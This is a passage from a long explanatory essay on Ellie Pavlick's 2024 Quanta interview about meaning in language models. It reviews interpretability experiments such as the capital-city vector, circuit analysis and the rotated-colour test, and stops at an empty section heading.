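# John Pavlus's 2024 Quanta interview with Ellie Pavlick on meaning inside language models

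## The interview and what Pavlick means by "meaning"

Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* is a short profile of Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, followed by an interview with her. It covers whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has any meaning behind the words it produces, and what a scientist would have to find inside the model to say so. Linguists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether the meaning of a word depends on something outside language. The language models Pavlick discusses provide a test case because they learned from text alone.

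The interview appeared on 25 April 2024. Its author, John Pavlus, is a contributing writer at Quanta, a science magazine that the Simons Foundation supports. According to Quanta Magazine's *John Pavlus*, his earlier articles there include two from 2021, on analogies and on neural networks' trouble with "same" and "different", and in 2025 he published an oral history of what ChatGPT did to language research. The piece opens with a few paragraphs profiling Pavlick before Pavlus's eight prompts, which are seven questions and a remark.

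Quanta condensed and edited the conversation, marking its insertions with square brackets. One is in Pavlick's definition, where she asks for a "causal role" and Quanta adds "in the model's behavior". The interview is a good guide to her outlook but less reliable for her exact claims. The academic article she had published nine months earlier helps with those. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) asks a narrower question, whether language models can serve as scientific models of how adult humans understand language. She deliberately argues for what she takes to be the minority answer, that they can.

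When Pavlus interviewed her, Pavlick had been Manning Assistant Professor of Computer Science since 2020 and also worked at Google DeepMind. She received tenure on 1 July 2024, according to Brown CS's *Vasileios Kemerlis And Ellie Pavlick Receive Promotions* (2024). Her staff page, Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick*, now lists her as Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science, associate professor of linguistics and an associate chair of the department. She also directs ARIA, a national institute for trustworthy AI assistants, which Brown Alumni Magazine reports began in 2025 with a $20 million grant.

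Pavlus builds the profile on a contrast between vague words and exact tests. Pavlick says "meaning" and "reasoning" with audible air quotes and likes the phrase "hand-wavy", which Pavlus takes as her way of keeping herself honest. He refers to natural language's "inherent mushiness", and she calls her own field "a little squishy". Pavlus asks whether she has found any of the structure she is looking for, and how such philosophical-sounding questions can be scientific. When she complains that people who dismiss the models do the subject a disservice, he reminds her that she has debunked inflated claims about them herself.

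Pavlick grants this. Work on "shallow heuristics", shortcuts that give right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, shaped her as a scientist. One example is *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, her 2019 paper with McCoy and Linzen. She says she distrusts even evaluations she designed carefully herself. In spring 2024 she also said that the models were "not human-level". Two years later, Millière and Buckner (2026) reported in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading models had matched or passed human performance on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. But Pavlick was talking about how the models reach their answers, which benchmark scores don't settle.

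### What there is to find inside a model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The network consists of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into the network.

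The network represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each word or word fragment starts with its own vector, which is the same wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of processing steps called layers, and each layer adds an update based on the rest of the passage. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" starts with no information about the sentence and picks up information from "class" as it passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a prediction.

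A representation is a pattern inside the model that stands for something and that later processing uses. Engineers often apply the word to any pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers require more, and Millière and Buckner show how one could test for it using subject-verb agreement. "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher first trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the vectors at one layer whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, but the model might not use it. So the researcher erases the information about number, leaves the rest alone, and checks which verb the model now produces. If the agreement breaks down, the model had been using the erased information. Experiments of this kind have found that it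 does break down.

Why go to such trouble over a machine that people built? Pavlick answered this a year later on the magazine's podcast, in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025). Researchers have the recipe for a language model, she said, much as a baker has one for a cake, and a baker can follow a recipe without knowing the chemistry. Asking the model for an explanation is no way round this. Its training rewards it for predicting what text is likely to follow a question, and nothing in that requires the answer to be a true report of its own workings. (She added that in her lab's studies such explanations had matched the models' behaviour better than she expected, and that the lab was trying to find out why.)

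### The working definition

Pavlick's definition starts from a decision. When she set up her research programme at Brown, she and her colleagues "decided that meaning involves concepts in some way". A person who uses the word "apple" to mean apple needs the concept of an apple, and that concept has to exist whether or not anybody says the word. Speaking puts into words something that is already there. If that is right, then a model that means anything by "apple" must also contain something that does the concept's job, and the task is to find it. She wants "something that I can grab within the neural network". To qualify, it has to meet three conditions:

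1. It stands for "apple" inside the model.
2. It allows the model to refer to that thing consistently by the same word.
3. It plays a causal role, with a connection to some inputs and outputs and not to others.

Pavlick leaves open what form this structure could take. It could be a subset of the network's weights, a linear algebraic operation over them or "some kind of geometric abstraction". A network has so many weights that someone searching it for a pattern that correlates with apples will probably find one. The causal condition makes the definition stricter. Pavlick explains in the 2023 article that without evidence of a causal link, a critic can dismiss any concept-like pattern as a by-product that has no effect.

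The same article gives an example of such a find, from an experiment Pavlick ran with Charles Lovering on networks that classify images. The images showed simple shapes in various arrangements, and each type of image had a nonsense name such as "dax" or "wix". The name depended on the shape, the layout and whether the lines were smooth or fuzzy, but the training labels gave only the names. The networks still formed representations of these properties. The same pattern stood for a circle in a "dax" and in a "wix", and the researchers could remove what a network held about shape, at a given layer, without damaging what it held about layout or line. That is roughly what Pavlick means by a connection to these inputs and not those. The setting was tiny, though, and the researchers had built the concepts into the data themselves.

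For language models, Pavlick points to work in which other researchers edited a stored fact so that the model treated Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The model's predictions about Curie's professional accomplishments changed to match. She says these methods are very new and each study deserves scrutiny, but she bases her case on different methods, models and tasks supporting the same conclusion.

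Pavlick's conditions omit a requirement that many philosophers would insist on. Millière and Buckner explain that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. Their example is a state in a frog's brain that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. The usual solution is to ask what evolution, or training in a model's case, selected the state to track. Pavlick's conditions leave this out. A pattern in a network that responds to apples and sometimes to pears, and that steers the model towards talking about apples, could meet all of them, and people could still dispute whether it means "apple" and is sometimes wrong or means something broader and is always right.

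Pavlick might not insist on the word "meaning." In the interview she says only that a structure of this kind "feels like something you could start to call 'meaning.'" Later she says that once there is a precise account of the behaviour, it is "kind of moot" whether anyone calls it meaning or representation. On the 2025 podcast she predicted that words like "understanding" and "knowing" would "fall apart into many smaller concepts" that science can make precise. On this reading, her definition is a tool for choosing experiments, and she could give up the word "meaning" without losing any of the results.

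### The rival accounts of meaning

Pavlick calls the link between meaning and concepts "a theoretical commitment that not everyone makes". Some philosophers hold that a word means the thing it refers to, so "apple" gets its meaning from apples. Others, following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, hold that a word's meaning is its use. Paul Grice explained meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* starts from his theory.

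The choice of account determines which experiments count as evidence. Suppose a researcher found a pattern inside a model that corresponded perfectly to the concept of an apple. On Grice's account, the model would still mean nothing by "apple" unless it had intentions. On the reference account, someone would have to show what connects the pattern to actual fruit. On some versions of the use account, a model without any such pattern could still mean something by "apple", as long as it used the word properly.

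In the 2023 article, Pavlick defends her starting point through conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning comes from its role in thought and inference. This theory also ties meaning to use, but mainly to use in calculation rather than communication. Someone adding up a column of figures is using meaningful symbols, whether or not they tell anyone the total. On this theory, a model with nothing to communicate could still use symbols meaningfully, depending on how it computes its output from its input. Pavlick says the view that meaning is largely internal computation is arguably dominant among linguists and cognitive scientists, but that her argument requires only that informed people can disagree about whether it is true.

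Millière and Buckner are more doubtful. They find it unclear whether the statistical patterns a model learns from predicting text amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them. They also point out that in Ned Block's original version of the theory, the network of concepts linked the senses to behaviour, and that a language model doesn't straightforwardly have either.

### Two senses of grounding

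That missing connection to the senses, usually called grounding, is the usual reason for denying that a text-only model can mean anything. Pavlick uses the word "grounding" in two ways. The first covers the "ton of nonlinguistic input" people have when they learn to speak, such as bodily sensations, emotions and being hungry or not. The second is a connection between a word and an internal representation. Her example is "democracy". Nobody can point at democracy the way they can point at an apple, but the word has meaning, and a person can think about the idea without speaking. She suggests that the word could be grounded in that idea in the head. A model without a body lacks the first kind of grounding but might have the second, and researchers can check whether it does.

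Not everyone would count the internal kind as grounding. *Language writ large*, an article on ChatGPT and meaning, reserves the term for the sensorimotor capacity that connects words to their referents, which it finds completely absent from language models. Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that some models trained only on text may achieve grounding, but it means a connection between a model's internal states and the world, whereas Pavlick means one between a word and something inside the model. One can accept her account of "democracy" and still ask what connects the model's internal representation of it to actual elections.

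Pavlick doesn't address that objection in the interview, but she gives two replies in her 2023 article. The first is that relations among concepts can carry meaning by themselves. The phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is clear from its definition, even without a baby to point to. The second is that, if meaning does require a link to the world, other people can provide it. Almost none of her readers has met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her because they got the name from someone who knows her. Pavlick argues that a model that reads what people wrote about things they had seen is linked to those things just as well as a human reader is.

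This seems right for names but less certain for a word like "red". A reader who has never met Jean Pavlick has met other grandmothers and brings that experience to the name, but a text-only model has no such experience. Pavlick has a partial answer in research on congenitally blind children, whose language develops largely as sighted children's does. But blind children have their other senses, so the research shows only that a speaker can do without sight, not without perception altogether.

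Pavlus raises the same issue when he asks how even colour could rest on internal concepts without perception. Pavlick suggests that a model might capture the relations between colours, such as that blue and red make purple, while missing what they look like. This differs slightly from her apple definition, which requires a single thing in the network that one can isolate. A concept made of relations may have no single location, and the relations can be tested without examining the model's internals.

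### No test of "apple"

Pavlick describes one result in which adding a single vector makes a model retrieve capital cities, and another in which a model copes with colour names whose numerical codes the researchers have shifted. None of the experiments in the article is about apples. Pavlick expects to return to the headline's question, whether AI knows what an apple is, at the end of a long job, "once we get it all in place". In 2024 she thought that the work needed over the next ten years was "not very sexy" and that it was too soon for big breakthroughs.

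To test whether a model has a meaning for "apple" in Pavlick's sense, researchers would look for a pattern that appears when a text is about the fruit, even if it says only "Granny Smith", but not when the text is about pears or the computer company. Removing the pattern should spoil what the model writes about apples without affecting what it writes about pears. Of the results Pavlick offers, the capital-city vector comes closest to this test, because the researchers changed something inside the model.

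## The vector that retrieves capital cities, and later evidence from inside models

The capital-city vector comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick traced how a language model gets from a country to its capital. Word2vec, a system from 2013, gave each word one fixed vector, and its designers found that adding and subtracting these vectors could complete analogies, such as king − man + woman = queen. Merullo and his co-authors wanted to know whether much larger and more complicated models still do something similar. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), most closely GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

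### Poland, Warsaw, Beijing

The researchers turned the model's running vector into a word after every layer, not just the last, which gave them its provisional answer at each step. One prompt gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. The early layers produced nonsense. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw" and stayed there. (The numbering starts at 0.)

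Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network, which then works only on the current word's vector. The change to "Warsaw" came from the feed-forward network in layer 19. The network outputs a vector that the model adds to the running vector, so the researchers could save that output and use it elsewhere.

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows why that might work. Suppose the first number identifies the country, and the second is 1 for a country and 5 for a capital. Poland is (2, 1) and Warsaw is (2, 5), so the update that turns Poland into Warsaw is (0, 4). Adding the same update to China, (7, 1), gives (7, 5), which is Beijing. The update came from a prompt about Poland but contains nothing specific to Poland. GPT-2 Medium's real vectors have about a thousand numbers, which aren't so neatly labeled.

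To try this on the real model, Merullo and colleagues used strings with no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which led the model to predict "China" next. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector saved from the Poland prompt, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

The vector worked less well across a dataset of 248 countries and territories. On average, it raised the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd among all the words the model could produce, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. (The average uses the reciprocals of the ranks, so placings near the top count most.) In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and the top word usually remained the country. Sometimes the wrong city came up, such as Vienna for Armenia. The same method did better at capitalising words,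 where the right answer came first 53.5% of the time, and worse at putting verbs into the past tense, at 7.8%.

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the intervention again worked well for capitalising words but had a very weak effect on retrieving capital cities. The researchers had worked out by hand which layers to replace in GPT-2 Medium, so it is unclear whether GPT-J retrieves capital cities differently or whether they intervened in the wrong layers.

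The mechanism also appeared only for one-to-one relations. GPT-2 Medium could name a country's official language 71% of the time, but it showed no sign of using this mechanism to do so. The toy vectors suggest a reason. Adding the same update to two different vectors always gives two different results, so no single update can take both Argentina and Spain to exactly the same point for "Spanish". This makes it hard to extend the finding from capitals to concepts like apples, because apples and pears are both fruit. When the researchers tested a relation of that type, naming the category an animal belongs to, the mechanism was missing.

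The vector also played no evident part when the answer was already in the prompt. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16 without "Poland" appearing first. The model could apparently copy the answer by attention. The researchers also removed 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, the largest model they studied, and asked it about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell 17% when the model could copy the colour word unchanged, but 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the word.

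### The interview's version

In the interview, Pavlick describes adding the vector to the question "What is the capital of France", and the model then retrieves "Paris". The main experiment was a stricter test because it included no question. When the prompt already asks for a capital, the answer can't be attributed entirely to the vector.

Her description is closer to a smaller test in an appendix, which used questions with no worked example. There the vector raised the share of expected answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. But GPT-2 Medium scored low without the vector partly because of how it phrased its answers. It responds to the Poland question with a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", while the researchers were looking for "Warsaw" immediately. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the model giving the expected word sooner.

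Pavlick also speaks of "a small place in the model", and the vector did come from a single layer. But when the researchers replaced only one layer's output with it, the right word moved up the model's ranking without reaching the top. They think the model makes similar updates over several layers in a row. The interview also gives the impression that the vector works nearly every time.

She claims more broadly that the model isn't just memorising. She says it could have stored the answers separately, "scattered all around", but instead breaks the information into pieces and "reasons" about it. The experiment is better evidence that the model breaks information into pieces than that it reasons. One operation works for many countries, so the model doesn't need a separate route to each capital. But it still has to learn each country's link to its capital, because nothing about Poland implies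 Warsaw. In the toy example, (0, 4) leads from Armenia to Yerevan only if training has put Yerevan in the right spot; otherwise, the nearest city could be Vienna. Merullo and colleagues explain many of the failures in their experiment similarly, saying the model probably hadn't formed a strong link between some less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals.

The model does memorise the pairs, but it seems to hold many of them in a common format that one operation can use. That is more organised than a list of answers, and it was not guaranteed. "Reasoning" seems too strong a word for it, even in Pavlick's quotation marks. The vector does best on the causal condition of her three conditions for meaning, although it stands for a relation, "capital of", rather than a thing like an apple.

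### "John gave a drink to"

Pavlick also mentions a task in which the answer is always in the prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the small version of GPT-2 unfinished sentences to complete. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and over 100,000 such sentences the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure is enough to get the answer:

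1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that is left.

The researchers found that the model does something close to this, mostly using 26 attention heads, which are components that pick out certain earlier words and copy information from them. Some of the 26 mark the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. To find them, the researchers replaced each head's output in the original run with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell.

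Their explanation still had gaps, and it failed the hardest of their tests. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. When a researcher removes a component to test it, another may take over and preserve the behaviour, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first one did nothing.

Pavlick calls this a "boring-ass problem" and grants that solving it doesn't feel like explaining intelligence, but she thinks the tools are what matter. Researchers might still need a new explanation for every kind of sentence, which would leave them little better off. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested this with a second task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). The prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour. Of the 32 most important heads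 across the colour and name tasks, 25 (78%) were the same.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The heads that steer attention away from the wrong name in the name task were active here too, but they didn't help because they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good support for Pavlick's view of dull problems, since her team used what it knew about one to improve the model's performance on another. But both tasks come down to copying the right word from a short list. A task that involves comparing numbers uses a quite different set of components, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

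### Ten unglamorous years

Pavlick expected work like this to take up the decade after 2024. She said researchers first need sound methods for finding representations, and developing those methods is detailed work that won't make headlines. Meanwhile, she said, the models will keep changing, and people will keep publishing results as "the breakthrough" when they probably aren't.

Less than three of those years have passed, but so far much of the work looks as she said it would. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the name task on the small GPT-2 model. Work on vector arithmetic has also advanced through better methods. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing in Llama-2-7b, a newer and larger model. With the model's raw vectors, sums of this kind gave the right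 word 47% of the time. The researchers suspected that information such as spelling was interfering. When they filtered the vectors using attention heads that copy the meanings of words, accuracy rose to 80%.

That makes the capital-city pattern less likely to be a quirk of GPT-2. But Feucht and colleagues measured only where the vectors lie. They didn't change the model's state and observe its output, so their study adds no causal evidence.

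### Telling the impossible from the unlikely

Pavlick had hoped to find something similar for more complicated concepts, and her group has since tried. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the last author, studies how models represent the plausibility of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

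The researchers gave models pairs of sentences that differed in category, took the vector at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences to get a vector for each contrast, such as impossible versus improbable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that vector. They built the vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on three others, some of which were strange for different reasons. For example, the original impossible events broke laws of physics, while the new ones included a person about to be born with two wings.

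In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat the usual method of comparing the probabilities the model gives each sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. Results for smaller models were mixed. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?*, the vectors could separate even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The tests also guarded against some shallow heuristics. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so vocabulary alone can't distinguish them.

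People don't always agree on what is possible, and the vectors reflected this too. The researchers fitted a statistical formula to people's answers, using each sentence's position along three of the vectors, and then predicted the answers for sentences they had left out. For comparison they did the same with sentence probabilities. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to… | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
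|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Lepori told Brown University that where people split evenly, the models also assigned roughly 50%. The percentages actually come from the formula, which the researchers had fitted to human answers, and the model supplied only the positions. Still, these positions were learned from text, and they carry a notable amount of information about where people disagree.

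The causal evidence is more limited. Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to two models as the models generated text, and call the results preliminary. Without a vector, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". With the vector for impossible events, it produced "new song" and "video game". Other continuations were ordinary or garbled. The main measure was how improbable the new words were under the unaltered model. This improbability rose in the expected order, from the vector for improbable events to those for impossible and inconceivable ones, but a vector that merely disrupted the model could also raise it.

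### One neuron, one concept?

Most researchers had given up on the simplest idea, that a network holds a concept in a single neuron (one of the units in a feed-forward network), because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still take this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Researchers usually train a second network to separate these mixed responses into cleaner features.

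In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the mixture was largely a misreading. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent oddities come from a neuron extending its range during training. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

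The essay drew a lot of praise and some doubt. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

There is also evidence for this. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at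 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is another reason to be careful with the idea that capitals come from one small place.

One of their examples shows how far this still is from meaning in Pavlick's sense. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its single contribution looks more like a name than the concept of a particular person. A neuron that added "apple" for both the fruit and the computer company would also contribute one thing, but it would fail to separate the two meanings.

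If Cammarata is right, researchers can study networks directly, and Pavlick's estimate of ten years may be too long. For now, the essay is also the kind of announcement she advised people to be wary of.

### The laboratories change course

Some of the newest tools refine the first step of the capital-city experiment, which was to read what a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for finding concepts at intermediate layers. Its main advance is the kind of unglamorous work Pavlick had in mind: it groups a model's internal states, treats each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

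She may have been less prepared for a change in what the laboratories want from such tools. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science. One reason is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so people can catch less by reading the text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

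This fits Pavlick's view that a complete account was a long way off and that the models would keep changing. But she described a decade of patient work on methods before reaching the deep questions, and two of the leading laboratories now choose much of their work for what it can contribute to safety sooner than that.

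## The rotated-colour test and what text alone can teach

Pavlick's other result is about colour. Patel and Pavlick (2022) only asked models questions and read the answers, whereas the capital-city researchers changed a model's internal state. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* tests whether a model trained only on text has learned how colours relate to one another. If it has, a few dozen examples should be enough for it to name colours that the examples leave out.

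An RGB code represents a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Red is (255, 0, 0). The codes are text, so a text-only model can read them, and they are also points in a three-dimensional space where similar colours tend to lie close together. Patel and Pavlick took 367 colour names with their codes and put 60 to 70 of the pairs in a prompt, followed by one more code for the model to name. They didn't retrain the models, so anything a model learned about the task came from the prompt.

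### Lost in the woods

Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so a model might name colours from memory. Patel and Pavlick explain their solution with the example of a person lost in the woods. If somebody points east and says it is north, the person will take west to be south. That is wrong, but it fits what they heard. They worked it out from how north and south relate, rather than from a memory of where each lies.

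The colour version rotates the whole space around an axis. For example, a quarter turn that leaves the blue value unchanged gives "red" the usual code for yellow, (255, 255, 0), and gives "yellow" the usual code for green. The distances between colours stay the same. A model that relies on memorised codes will get the names wrong, while a model that has learned how colours relate can infer the new arrangement from the examples and apply it to other colours. Patel and Pavlick used turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the results.

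They also assigned the names to the codes at random to make a world in which knowing the relations is no help. Without it, a good score in the rotated worlds would be hard to interpret, because a model could score points just by answering "blue" a lot, since many of the names contain "blue". The scrambled world gives an idea of how much such habits can raise a score.

### GPT-3's scores

The largest model they tested was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. These are the percentages of its first answers that were right:

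| Test colours | Scoring | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | Part of the name is enough | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| From an untaught region | Part of the name is enough | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Drawn at random | Exact name only | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| From an untaught region | Exact name only | 19% | 20% | 8% |

For the untaught region, the prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from around one of them, such as shades of red, and the test used colours from elsewhere, such as shades of blue. (The paper's main text gives a score of over 40% for this harder test, but in its tables that score belongs to the random draw.)

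Rotating the colours barely reduced GPT-3's performance, but scrambling them reduced it a lot. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes this as evidence that the model wasn't using a look-up table, which seems right. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a colour code with no examples, it produced the right name only 7.3% of the time.

The usual scoring was generous in giving "red" full marks for "deep tuscan red", and the 42% falls by more than half if only exact names count. It was also harsh in some ways, marking "wine" wrong for "dark red" although the two colours are close. GPT-3's answers were 96 units from the right colour on average, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

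The paper doesn't explain how GPT-3 got 8% of exact matches right in a scrambled world. Nothing in such a world connects an untaught code to its name, and guessing among 367 names would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The same tables give the smallest model a score of 100% in three places, which looks like a misprint, so these numbers need some caution.

The four smaller models, versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly failed. The best of them correctly named 16% of the randomly drawn colours in the original world and 11% in the scrambled one. They often gave the wrong kind of answer. Across all the tasks, only 53% of the smallest model's answers were words of the right category, compared with 98% of GPT-3's.

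Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with compass directions, using a grid of zeros in which a single 1 marked the position. The prompt gave GPT-3 examples of north, east and northeast, and it then had to name south, west and southwest. It got 30% right in the original world, 29% in the rotated ones and 8% in the scrambled one. But when the examples covered only north, south, east and west, it scored 12% on northeast and the other compounds, about what guessing among the eight directions would give. This counts against the idea that GPT-3 had a full map of directions, because northeast is the direction between north and east. It did better on new compounds when the prompt included a few others, so part of the trouble may have been that the earlier examples didn't show that compounds were possible answers.

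### The interview's version

In the Quanta interview, Pavlick describes a test in which researchers give the model a colour's name and it should return the code. In the paper, they gave the model the code and asked for the name. Writing three correct numbers is a different task from picking a word, so the paper's scores don't show how well GPT-3 would have produced the codes.

Pavlick also understates how many examples the model was given. In her description, it learns the codes for red and blue and then infers the code for purple. The real prompts had more than sixty examples, and Patel and Pavlick found that five weren't enough.

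Pavlick says the model "performed well" and gives no numbers. Getting 41% right is impressive with 367 names to choose from, but GPT-3 still got most of them wrong. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so its results don't show the limits of what current models can do.

### Could nearby numbers be enough?

Patel and Pavlick themselves raise the most serious doubt. They say a rough sense of which numbers are close, which a model can learn from text, may be enough to tell these colours apart. A model could find the example whose code is nearest to the new one and reuse its name. That would work as well in a rotated world as in the original, since rotation preserves all distances, and it would fail in a scrambled world. So the experiment makes memorised codes an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out this shortcut, which is the kind of shallow heuristic Pavlick warns about.

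Success in the untaught region is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt always included the basic colours. The model could answer "blue" for navy blue and get full marks. The exact-match scores are better evidence because the right name wasn't among the examples. Even then, a model might produce "dark blue" by combining words from "dark red" and "blue". GPT-3 must have brought some knowledge of colour words to the task, but it's hard to say how much of the colour space that knowledge covered.

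### Colour words without codes

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out the codes and looking at a model's vectors for colour words. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Pavlick, did this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took 18 common colour words from a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and checked whether words with similar vectors stood for colours that look similar to people. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the model BERT reached 0.26 at its best layer when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. The relation was no longer statistically significant when the researchers shuffled the colours.

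So text carries some of the structure of colour perception. But fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. Much of the structure seems learnable from which words tend to occur together.

Two studies from 2026 look at newer models, though neither repeats the rotation test. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found that the middle layers of several open models represent colours in a ring much like the colour wheel, and that the ring fades in later layers. But their prompts gave each colour as a hex code, which is an RGB code in another notation, so the closeness of the numbers may partly explain this result too.

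*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used thousands of colour descriptions in several languages and found a much weaker match with perception. The match ranged from about 0 to 0.2 across six models, on a scale up to 1. For most descriptions it peaked in the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last. Abdou and colleagues used a different measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They also used only common words, and in the newer study, descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched perception three to four times as well at their peak as those without one, such as "dull teal".

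Loyola and colleagues also found that a model's arrangement of colours in one language resembled its arrangement in another far more than it resembled human vision. They conclude that the models learn how languages talk about colour rather than how colours look. Still, a simple classifier using one model's sixth layer could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, so the layer contains a good deal of information about colour even if the overall arrangement doesn't match human vision.

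### Matching words to pictures

Vision models, which learn from images rather than text, offer a broader comparison. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues made two vectors for each of several thousand things. One was the average of a vision model's vectors for photographs of the thing, and the other came from a language model's vectors for its name. They used 70% of the pairs to find the rotation that best lined up the two spaces, then tested it on the rest.

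With the best combination of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for 64% of the things tested, and it was the nearest word for about 5%. When the researchers shuffled the words, the 64% fell below 1%. Larger language models matched the vision models better. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier paper by Merullo and others, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, in which a linear transformation of an image's vector was enough to make a language model write a relevant caption. That is a stronger kind of result than similarity between vectors, because the language model could use the converted vector.

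Li and colleagues argue that the similarity must come from the world, because the world is all the two kinds of model have in common. This goes a little too far. People wrote the text, took the photographs and sorted them into categories, and the vision models that scored highest had learned to predict such categories. Vision models that had learned only to fill in missing parts of images provide better evidence. They scored lower but still far above chance.

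### From relations to reference

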